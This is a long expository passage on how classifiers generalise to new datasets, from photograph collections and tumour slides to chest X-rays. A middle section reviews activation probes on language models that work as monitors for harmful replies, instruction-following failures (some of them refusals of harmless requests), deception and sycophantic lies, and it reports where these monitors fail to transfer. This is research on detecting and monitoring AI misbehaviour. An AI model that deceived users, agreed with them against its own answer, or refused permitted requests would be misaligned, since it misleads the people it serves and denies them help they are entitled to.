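At about the time Foster's group was working on digits, computer-vision researchers were moving similar classifiers between collections of photographs. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros first trained a linear SVM to tell which of 12 well-known collections an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, and was still improving as they added training images. Some images were easy to place because one collection might have more street scenes and another more single objects. But when they used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still named the right collection 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The cars differed between collections. For example, Caltech101 favoured side views, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

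### Cars and people in six collections

Torralba and Efros then treated six datasets as domains, training on each one alone and testing on all six. For classification, they used an SVM with a Gaussian kernel to decide whether an image contains a car, based on features that count small visual patterns. For detection, they used a linear SVM to find the part of an image that shows the car, based on features that describe edge directions. They repeated both tasks looking for people instead of cars.

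They measured performance by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of positives among the images that a classifier ranks at or above a given point. AP is the average of the precision at each positive's rank. If there are $P$ positives and the $k$-th of them has rank $r_k$, then

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}.$$

If there are two positives and they are ranked first and fourth, AP is the average of 1 and 2/4, or 75%. A random ranking has an AP close to the share of positives in the test, which was about 5% for classification and 0.05% for detection.

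| Task | Classifier | AP on the training collection | AP on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying cars | Gaussian-kernel SVM | 53.4% | 27.5% |
| Detecting cars | Linear SVM | 72.4% | 44.8% |
| Classifying people | Gaussian-kernel SVM | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Detecting people | Linear SVM | 71.1% | 45.6% |

The losses range from 20 to 28 points. They don't show whether the kernel helped, because classification and detection used different features and test sets. Some collections being harder than others can't explain the losses, because both averages weight the six test collections equally.

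A single classifier's accuracy on a new dataset depends heavily on how hard the test images are. The car classifier trained on Caltech101, an easy dataset, scored 96.9% there and averaged 26.7% on the other five collections, a fall of 70 points. Classifiers trained on those five collections averaged only 44.6% on their own test images. The Caltech101 classifier was therefore about 18 points worse than classifiers trained and tested on the same collection, and the other 52 points of the fall come from harder test images.

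The PASCAL classifier for people seemed to improve when it moved, scoring 20.7% on PASCAL and an average of 27.1% on five other collections. The average rose because the classifier scored about 50% on Caltech101 and MSRC, where people are easy to recognize. It scored between 11% and 14% on the other three. Classifiers trained and tested on the same collection averaged 48.3% across these five, so despite its apparent gain of 6 points, the PASCAL classifier fell 21 points short of them. The percent drop here is −31%, but this measure doesn't show how good the starting score was.

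In four of the 24 combinations of task, object and test collection, a classifier trained on another collection beat the one trained on the test collection itself, though never by more than 1.8 points. For example, the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0% on PASCAL's cars, against 35.2% for PASCAL's own.

Torralba and Efros also estimated how many examples from one collection it takes to replace an example from another. For a car detector tested on PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth 0.26 PASCAL examples, so matching 1,000 PASCAL examples would take about 3,850 from LabelMe. For a detector tested on LabelMe, one SUN09 example was worth 0.91 LabelMe examples, so SUN09 data was nearly as useful there as LabelMe's own. These estimates assume that both learning curves have the same shape. If performance with LabelMe data levelled off at a lower point, no number of LabelMe examples would be enough.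 The researchers saw no levelling off, but even their largest training sets were small by current standards.

### When only the negatives change

Collections can differ in which scenes they include, how photographers frame an object and what counts as a car. They also differ in their negatives. Torralba and Efros tested the effect of negatives separately by training a detector on one collection and testing it on positives from that collection and negatives from all six, keeping the number of negatives the same.

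This test is like testing the digit classifier on odd digits, but with photographs. The classifier and the positives are unchanged, so any fall in the score must come from unfamiliar negatives that the classifier ranks too high. As with the digits, a flat boundary that separates cars from the known negatives may not put new negatives on the correct side. This test is milder because some of the negatives still come from the training collection.

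| Training collection | Cars, own negatives | Cars, all negatives | People, own negatives | People, all negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 67.6% | 53.8% | 67.4% | 52.2% |
| LabelMe | 62.4% | 51.3% | 68.6% | 58.0% |
| PASCAL | 56.3% | 47.1% | 53.8% | 42.6% |
| ImageNet | 60.5% | 65.2% | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| Caltech101 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |
| MSRC | 74.5% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 71.5% |

On the first three collections, AP fell by 9 to 15 points, or about a fifth of its starting value. On MSRC it fell by about 5 points for both objects, although Torralba and Efros count MSRC among the collections without a drop. They suggest that Caltech101 and MSRC are too easy for new negatives to matter much.

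The ImageNet detectors scored higher when the test included negatives from the other collections. Torralba and Efros credit the variety of ImageNet's negatives, which would fit the digit experiments, where the classifier failed after seeing only four kinds of negative. Variety can explain why the ImageNet detectors didn't get worse, but for their scores to rise, the other collections' negatives must have been easier to reject than ImageNet's own.

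On average across the six collections, the new negatives lowered the score for cars by 5.9 points, compared with 27.6 points when the whole test set came from another collection. Most of the drop in the full test therefore seems to have other causes, such as unfamiliar kinds of car.

AP also exaggerates the effect of a few false alarms in a test like this one, with 10 positives and 20,000 negatives. If a perfect detector starts ranking ten negatives above all the positives, its AP falls from 100% to 33%, but its AUROC falls only to 0.9995. A 14-point loss could therefore come from a handful of new false alarms. The digit classifier failed much more severely, since it probably mistook at least two fifths of the odd digits for 2s.

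Torralba and Efros think missing negatives may matter more for whole-image classification. Almost every photograph of a boat contains water, so a classifier can do well by recognizing water. It would learn to distinguish boats from water only if the negatives included rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They did not test this because it would take a huge number of labelled negatives.

### Separating shared weights from dataset weights

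If each collection has its own peculiarities, a classifier could try to learn them separately and then discard them. In *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues built a linear SVM that does this. The weights for dataset $i$ are the sum of a shared part $w$ and an adjustment $\Delta_i$. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\|\Delta_i\|^2+\sum_{i,j}\Big[C_1\,\ell(y_{ij}\,w\cdot x_{ij})+C_2\,\ell\big(y_{ij}(w+\Delta_i)\cdot x_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

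where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th image in dataset $i$, $y_{ij}$ is its label, 1 or −1, and $\ell(z)=\max(0,1-z)$ is the usual SVM loss. The $C_1$ term requires the shared weights to classify every training image from every dataset. The $C_2$ term requires the adjusted weights to classify images from their own dataset only. On a new dataset, the classifier uses $w$ alone. A very large $\lambda$ forces the adjustments to zero, which turns the method back into a pooled SVM.

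The adjustments picked up recognizable characteristics of the datasets. The one for cars in SUN09 weighted the sky heavily, since many of its cars are on open highways, and the one for Caltech101 concentrated on the centre of the image. When the researchers trained and tested on the same four collections, a pooled SVM had an average AP of 69.9% for cars. Separate SVMs, each trained and tested on one collection, averaged 74.3%, so pooling the data had made performance worse on the training collections. The adjusted weights recovered nearly all of the loss, averaging 74.2%.

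Khosla and colleagues tested performance on unseen datasets by training on three collections and testing on the fourth, for five kinds of object. The shared weights beat the pooled SVM by an average of 2.8 AP points in classification and 0.7 in detection. Khosla and colleagues report an improvement in 24 of 25 classification cases, but five objects and four collections make only 20, so the count seems to include the average for each object. The gain is consistent but small compared with the losses Torralba and Efros had measured.

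One possible reason is that the penalties on the weights do little to distinguish stable features from unstable ones. If we hold the dataset weights $w_i$ of one feature fixed and ignore the $C_1$ term, the best shared weight for $n$ datasets is

$$w=\frac{\lambda\sum_i w_i}{1+n\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, a feature with weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 in three datasets gets a shared weight of 0.3, and so does one with a weight of 0.4 in all three. A T-statistic would be much higher for the second. The $C_1$ term must therefore account for much of the shared weights' performance. An earlier method lacked this term, and Khosla's group found that its shared weights did worse than a pooled SVM.

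### Probes on large networks

Better features raise accuracy on new datasets without closing the gap, as Tommasi and colleagues found when they gave their SVMs features from a neural network. Researchers now ask whether the same gap appears with probes, which are small classifiers fitted to a large network's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. Fitting a probe leaves the network unchanged. Many probes are ordinary logistic regressions that use several thousand activations as features.

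With that many features, a probe can succeed in-domain even on an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the inputs from a sufficiently wide network with random weights. They tested probes on a pretrained image network that locate people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. The correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 for new scenes in the same drawing style, but 0.65 for scenes in a different style. For an untrained network, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Pretraining therefore helped on the new style, though the test was slightly generous because it used unlabelled images from that style to centre the features.

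In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) looked for a general sign of language proficiency in seven text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine collections in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 to C2. They fitted three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of small neural network at many layers of each model. They tested these classifiers on a held-out fifth of the pooled essays and, separately, on one whole collection after training on the other eight.

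The score was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the squared errors in predicted levels with those after randomly shuffling the predictions:

$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{mean squared error after shuffling}}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. Averaged over all probes, it was 0.587 on held-out essays and 0.379 on a held-out collection. The paper reports this as a 37.9% drop, but its two averages give 35%.

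Kappa can fall without the errors getting larger, because it compares them with the errors that shuffled predictions would have. A mean squared error of 0.4 gives a kappa of 0.8 if shuffling raises it to 2, but only 0.2 if shuffling raises it to 0.5. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays are at one of two neighbouring levels, so even shuffled predictions would have small errors. The researchers' baseline, which used only the length of the essay and the average lengths of its sentences and words, helps to allow for this. Its kappa fell from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of what they had gained from the networks' activations didn't carry over to a new collection.

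Some of the loss may come from differences in grading. Three raters graded the Arabic essays, but the grades in one of the Portuguese collections came from the courses the learners were attending. The same essay could therefore get different labels in different collections. The probes were also trained on eight collections, which gave them far more variety to learn from than Torralba and Efros gave their classifiers.

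### Which kinds of conversation cover the others

The value of that variety depends on what a probe is meant to recognize. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied probes that monitor conversations with a language model for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that follow the user's instructions. Each concept had four to six domains, each a different kind of conversation. The domains for high-stakes situations included medical transcripts and records of a model using software tools.

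The main experiments used linear probes on Gemma-3-27B. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on the concept's other kinds, first with conversations written by language models and then with ones from existing datasets. The experiments also measured how many training examples were needed for half of the achievable improvement. The last column of the table divides the number needed from a mixture of all kinds by the number needed from the test kind alone. A ratio of 1 means that examples of every kind are equally useful, and a ratio equal to the number of kinds means that examples of one kind don't help with the others.

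| Concept | Kinds | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, existing data | Ratio, generated and existing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 1, 1.5 |
| Harmful reply | 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | about 2, 2.5 |
| Reply follows instructions | 6 | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 5, 4.7 |

High-stakes probes transferred well to new kinds of conversation, but instruction probes transferred less well. On the existing datasets, training without the test kind achieved 95% of the full mixture's improvement for high-stakes situations but only 51% for instructions. Instruction probes were no harder to train on any one kind of conversation, since all three concepts needed only about 7 to 17 examples of the test kind for half the improvement. But a reply can fail to follow instructions in several ways, such as refusing a harmless request or contradicting a document,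 and learning to spot one failure helped little with the others.

Checkervarty suggests estimating the ratio $R$ from the number of kinds $K$ and the AUROC $T$ on other kinds:

$$R = 1+2(K-1)(1-T).$$

For instructions on existing data, this gives an estimate of 5.1, close to the measured 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two for 12 of the 14 kinds on existing data and 8 of 13 on generated data. It can help a developer decide how many examples of each known kind to collect, but it does not cover kinds that nobody has thought of. Only three concepts were tested, so it is also unclear how many others behave like the high-stakes one.

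Even high-stakes probes can transfer badly when trained on narrower data. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained such probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations, using single messages written by a language model. On real conversations with several turns, AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28, and the best probe scored 0.774. Checkervarty's probes averaged 0.969 on the same conversations after training on 590 generated examples. But the network was larger, and the prompts used to generate the examples described the kinds of conversation in the test, so the test domain wasn't entirely new to the probes.

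Bajwa and Poesio also trained probes to detect deception. The answers in each training pair were identical, and only the instructions to be honest or deceptive differed. Several probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out pairs. The best score was 0.992 on a new dataset with the same structure, but 0.706 on role-playing scenarios where deceptive and honest answers were worded differently. An earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on those scenarios, and Bajwa and Poesio think model size probably explains the difference. For high-stakes probes, though, they cite results that rose only from 0.887 to 0.916 between an 8-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, so size probably doesn't explain most of that shortfall.

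### Whether truth probes transfer

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines one of the striking successes of probes that separate true statements from false ones, reported by Marks and Tegmark in 2023. They fitted probes to statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Accuracy was 97% on Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. A classifier trained on the same number statements but given only their wording was right on 49% of the translations, so the probes can't have relied on wording alone.

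A perfect score on new topics can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography had an AUROC of 1.000 on lies about science and history. However, all three datasets used the same template for lying, and the paper acknowledges that a stricter test would change the format of the deception.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) fitted logistic regression to the activations of four language models to recognize correct answers to medical exam questions, then tested several kinds of change separately. AUROC fell by about 0.03 when the questions came from new medical specialties, and by about 0.10 when a language model had rewritten them in other styles, such as clinical notes or casual messages. It fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other collections of exam questions. The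 researchers rewrote some questions from the collection with the larger drop in the format of the training questions, and concluded that format did not explain the loss. Changing the dataset hurt performance more than changing the topic, much as it had with photographs of cars.

The definition of the label can also change between datasets. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes for five types of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, transferred well across those types. But their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, and on a test where the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest.

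In the pretence test, true statements count as lies because they go against what the user asked for, so a perfect detector of literal truth would get every label backwards. A probe trained on the pretence data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of truth. Reversing its answers would give about 0.72, so it had learned something about truth, but with the wrong sign for the other domains.

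Probes trained on all the domains together did well on every one. A single linear rule can therefore work across these domains, but this doesn't show that it would work on a new one, because the training data included labels from every domain tested. Ying's group also separated shared and domain-specific parts, as Khosla and colleagues had done with SVMs. The group found several directions in the activations that worked across domains and removed them. Probes trained on what remained still worked in their own domain but were close to chance elsewhere. A probe trained on one domain can use both kinds of direction, and its accuracy in that domain can't show how much it depends on each.

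The angle between two probes' weight vectors is a poor guide to whether they will transfer. Ying and colleagues had more success with a version that takes account of how the new domain's activations vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The weight vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are at right angles. But if the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01, this measure is 0.98, because the two probes differ only in a feature that hardly varies. It explained 98% of the variation in cross-domain AUROC, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. Calculating it requires a probe already trained on the new domain, however, so it explains a failure better than it can forecast one.

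Training on more datasets has also improved results on datasets that supplied no labels. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on one task often fail on others. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compares classifiers trained on one dataset with classifiers trained on three, testing both on a dataset not used in training. Training on three raised scores on the new dataset by 23 to 42 points for versions of Qwen2, Mistral and Llama, but by at most 5 points for three sizes of the much older GPT-2. Variety therefore helps only if the network's activations contain something that the datasets share.

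Another approach is to remove shortcuts from a single training set. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) did this for a probe meant to detect wrong answers to trivia questions. Wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or phrasing, which a probe can exploit. They therefore added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was accurate. Every kind of answer appeared equally often with accurate and inaccurate words, so the probe could not use length or phrasing alone to make that judgment.

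With small neural networks as probes, this method beat ordinary training in five of six tests on new datasets. On Gemma-2-2B, AUROC rose from 0.654 to 0.745 on one new dataset and from 0.541 to 0.653 on the other, while in-domain AUROC fell from 0.769 to 0.759. The two methods use activations from different points in the text, so the shortcuts may not account for the whole difference.

Linear probes did worse than the neural networks in five of the six tests, but the task puts them at a disadvantage. Whether the added word is accurate depends on whether two things match, and no linear rule can compute a match from separate features for each. The exception was Qwen2.5-3B on questions about obscure subjects, where the best probe was the simplest one, which uses the difference between the average activations of the two classes as its weights. Its AUROC was 0.672, compared with 0.573 for the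 neural network, although this may partly reflect how often the model asked for clarification, which the researchers' labels counted as a wrong answer. The same probe had scored 0.541 on validation data from the training domain, the lowest of the four, so anyone choosing a probe by that score would have rejected it.

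## Whether in-domain accuracy predicts accuracy on a new domain

Developers usually choose among classifiers by in-domain scores, often because they have no others. This makes sense if the classifiers that do best on known domains also do best on new ones, even if all of them are less accurate there. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) with more than 3,000 models, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours, kernel machines, random forests and many deep networks.

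They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its in-domain accuracy, with both axes on probit scales, which stretch the region near 100%. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in new-data accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, collected to match the original | 1,060 | 0.997 |
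| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, collected to match the original | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained networks | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, networks trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

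Classical methods fell on the same lines as deep networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. On these datasets, more examples from the training domain improved accuracy on new data, but only by the amount the line gives for the gain in in-domain accuracy.

### Large drops on a straight line

A close linear fit between in-domain and new-domain accuracy does not show how large the drop will be. Mania and Sra (2020) report in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* that models lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2, even though $R^2$ was 0.996.

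Suppose that plotting new-domain accuracy against in-domain accuracy on probit scales gives a line with a slope of 0.7 that passes through 50% on both axes. A classifier with 80% in-domain accuracy then gets 72% on the new domain, one with 95% gets 87.5%, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. In-domain accuracy ranks the three correctly, but the best one's error rate is about five times as high on the new domain. A developer who needs 95% accuracy on the new domain therefore needs about 99% in-domain.

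The slope can be much lower. A line through 50% on both axes and through the even-odd digit classifier, which scored 99.5% in-domain and 65% on odd digits, has a slope of 0.15. On that line, 90% accuracy on odd digits would require an in-domain error rate below one in a trillion. Foster's group didn't publish the scores that would show whether digit classifiers fall on a line, but if they did, raising in-domain accuracy would be an impractical way to reach high accuracy on odd digits.

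A classifier can also move above the line by getting worse. If coin tosses replace half the answers of the classifier with 95% accuracy in-domain and 87.5% on the new domain, its accuracy falls to 72.5% in-domain and 68.8% on the new domain. For a classifier with 72.5% in-domain accuracy, the line with slope 0.7 gives only 66.2% on the new domain, so the damaged classifier is now above it. Miller and colleagues point out this kind of construction and recommend that papers report both accuracies.

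Finding the line that relates in-domain accuracy to accuracy on a new domain takes labelled examples from the new domain. Miller and colleagues suggest that if a line holds for one change of domain, it is reasonable to expect lines for similar changes. That is useful for choosing a model, but a developer can't use it to work out the slope for a hospital that has supplied no data.

### Tumour slides without a line

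The clearest exception is Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tumour slides from five Dutch hospitals. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95% at a new hospital.

Miller and colleagues tried several changes to see what would restore the line.

| Change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Average each model over ten training runs | 0.39 |
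| Average, and stop training at the best accuracy on known hospitals | 0.77 |
| Average, and stop at the best accuracy on a separate new hospital | 0.46 |
| Start from networks pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 |
| Randomly vary the colours of training images | 0.77 |
| Vary the colours and average over ten runs | 0.95 |

Averaging alone didn't reduce the scatter, so luck in single training runs can't explain it. Varying the colours reduced it a lot and also raised average accuracy at the new hospital. The colour changes imitate differences between hospitals' slides, so staining and imaging probably cause much of the scatter. However, all the models trained with varied colours had fairly high in-domain accuracy, and the close linear relationship between in-domain and new-hospital accuracy might not hold for weaker models.

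Another possible explanation is the small number of slides. The test hospital supplied only ten, and patches from one slide resemble each other, so a model may get whole groups of them right or wrong together. Miller and colleagues simulated this with photographs of aeroplanes and cats, building a test set of 10,000 images from altered copies of a few originals. With very few originals per class, $R^2$ was 0.66, compared with 0.94 with hundreds. Repetition in the training set lowered $R^2$ much less, to 0.89 even with two originals per class.

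The in-domain test may also be too easy, since its patches come from the same slides as the training patches. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset had a similar flaw: its training and test sets included photographs from the same burst of shots. On that version the correlation was far weaker, and pretrained networks had similar in-domain scores but very different scores at new locations.

Three training hospitals may be too few for a model to learn which differences between slides to ignore. The experiments didn't vary the number of hospitals, so they can't test this. The wildlife dataset has hundreds of training cameras and a clearer trend, but it differs from Camelyon17 in too many other ways to show whether the number of training domains is the reason.

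### Why the points line up

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the probits of in-domain and new-domain accuracy fall roughly on a line. Examples with label $y = \pm 1$ follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with unit weight vector $\theta$ gives these examples scores with mean $y\,\theta\cdot\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so the probit of its accuracy is $\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma$.

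In the new domain, the centre becomes $y(\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta)$ and the spread becomes $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. The probit of the new accuracy is then

$$\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma}+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

The first term is the old probit times a constant, which gives a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term scatters the points only slightly, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. With 10,000 dimensions, $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is typically about 0.01 in magnitude.

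The result depends on the change of domain being unrelated to what the classifiers learned, and on the data keeping the same pattern of variation. Miller and colleagues tested the second condition by adding noise to CIFAR-10 test images. The $R^2$ between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the noisy ones was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in every direction, and 0.93 when it had the same pattern of variation as the images.

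Mania and Sra start instead from the fact that models make similar mistakes. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made mistakes independently, the weaker one would be right and the stronger one wrong on 14% of images. Among 66 ImageNet models, this figure was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for about three quarters of them. Better models mostly classify correctly the images that worse models do, plus some harder ones.

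Suppose this ordering is perfect for three models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. Then all three models classify 60% of the images correctly, only the top two are right on another 10%, and only the best is right on a further 10%. If a new domain changes how common each group is by only a limited factor, all three accuracies must move together. For a change as large as the one from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, Mania and Sra's bound puts the middle model within 5.5 points of the line through the other two. If the models made independent mistakes, a change of the same size could put it 16 points off the line.

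The ordering alone isn't enough. If the three groups became 50%, 40% and 0% of images, the accuracies would be 50%, 90% and 90%, and the middle model would be 20 points above the line. An unstable feature can cause a large change like this. For example, if a classifier that uses the background is more accurate in training than one based on shape, then cows on sand, which only the shape-based classifier gets right, are rare in the training data, though they are common in a desert.

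Miller and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images, without training them on CIFAR-10. The networks' accuracies on the old and new test sets fell on a different line, closer to the one where the two accuracies are equal. Training on CIFAR-10 moved the networks back to the original line. Part of the drop in accuracy on the new test set therefore seems to come from fitting the training domain, and part from the new images being harder for networks.

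### When the better classifier does worse

Both explanations depend on the change being mild or unrelated. A two-feature example shows what can happen when it is neither. Let the spread $\sigma$ be 1, and let the positive examples be centred at $(1, 1)$ in training but at $(1, -1)$ in the new domain, so that the second feature reverses.

| Weight on the unstable feature, relative to the stable one | In-domain accuracy | New-domain accuracy |
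|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 67% |
| 1 | 92% | 50% |

The classifier with the best in-domain accuracy is now the worst on the new domain. The last step is especially harmful, because it raises in-domain accuracy by one point but lowers accuracy on the new domain by 17.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks that Koh's group had trained on Camelyon17 with different random seeds, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for between one and ten passes over the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised accuracy on the known hospitals and lowered it at the new one.

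The in-domain differences were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained linear classifiers in groups of 24, with a penalty that pushed those in each group to rely on different features. The in-domain accuracy of these classifiers varied much more, and as it increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. When the researchers plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks on one chart, the points formed a vertical line and the reversal was no longer visible. Earlier studies could easily have missed it for the same reason.

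The penalty produces classifiers that nobody would normally train, so the wide pattern doesn't describe the usual choice between models. It does show that some classifiers are more accurate at the new hospital, and that picking the highest in-domain score discards them. Teney and colleagues also found reversals on four of five other datasets using ordinary training methods. But they say there is no reliable way to identify which models will do well on new data.

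Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues studied more than 20,000 networks in *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) and found that the relation between in-domain and new-domain accuracy varied by dataset. On some datasets, new-domain accuracy rose steadily with in-domain accuracy. On others, the gains grew or shrank as in-domain accuracy rose, and on Colored MNIST the correlation was negative. They also compared training algorithms that adapt the step size for each weight, such as Adam, with simpler ones that don't. In-domain accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups, but among networks matched for in-domain accuracy, those trained with the simpler algorithms did better on new domains in 11 of 12 tasks.

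Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can also be enough to break the relation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on a new domain.

### Whether the benchmarks test for unstable features

Most benchmarks show accuracy on a new domain rising with in-domain accuracy, which is odd if unstable features do as much harm as theory suggests. Averaging may hide some of the harm, as Salaudeen and colleagues' search through the Dutch tumour slides suggested. Their chest X-ray results are more extreme. Across 1,800 models trained on four collections of X-rays, in-domain accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on a fifth collection, but −0.60 with accuracy on a selected 55,000 of that collection's 71,433 images. Accuracy on the remaining quarter must therefore have risen steeply enough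 to outweigh the decline on the selected images. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest.

Some accounts overstate this result. Jarvis, in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. Those percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. A correlation of −0.3 is a weak tendency across hundreds of models, so it doesn't mean the top model came last. The 6% figure is for the PACS image dataset, where the reversal was confined to a small part of the test set.

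In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a change of domain would expose a model's reliance on unstable features. Under these conditions, models with higher in-domain accuracy no longer tend to have higher accuracy on the new domain. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed that trend, so they conclude that these datasets don't test for reliance on unstable features. This would also help explain why pooled training has been so hard to beat on them.

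Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with X-rays of collapsed lungs. In one dataset, many patients already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A classifier that relies on the tube can score well on such data and miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. If the test hospital's X-rays also show tubes, classifiers that detect tubes better will score higher there too, so accuracy on the two datasets will rise together.

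Whether such a benchmark is "misspecified" depends on what it is meant to measure. Typical hospitals are the right place to test how a model will do at a typical new hospital, and it is good news if models with higher in-domain accuracy also do better there. Testing whether a model relies on chest tubes requires a hospital where the tubes don't go with the diagnosis. The lines Miller's group found are evidence about how models will do in typical new settings, but they provide very little evidence about whether a model relies on a cue like chest tubes.

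A good score on one new test set is weak evidence that a model has avoided unstable features in general. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several new test sets per task and measured how their scores on these sets correlated after removing the effect of in-domain performance. It found that scores on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another.

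### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Medical studies test this directly by running a classifier on data from an outside hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and measured AUROC on patients outside the training set.

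| Training data | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The NIH network lost 0.055 in AUC when tested at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network lost 0.085 when tested at NIH. But when the networks were compared on the same patients, the NIH network had the larger deficit. It scored 0.107 below the local network at Mount Sinai, while the Mount Sinai network scored only 0.033 below the local one at NIH. Mount Sinai's X-rays seem to have been easier to rank, which made the NIH network's loss look smaller and the Mount Sinai network's loss look larger.

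The drops in Indiana were not statistically significant, but only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% interval for the NIH network in Indiana ran from 0.644 to 0.807, so the data are compatible with a drop of 0.1.

The network trained on both hospitals' data had the highest internal score, an AUROC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' test patients combined, but it scored only 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. The combined score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. As a result, in about 73% of pairs of one positive and one negative X-ray, the positive came from Mount Sinai and the negative from NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, regardless of what the lungs show, gets all these pairs right and had an AUROC of 0.861.

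A network could follow that rule, because the X-rays reveal where they came from. Another network identified the hospital system correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images.

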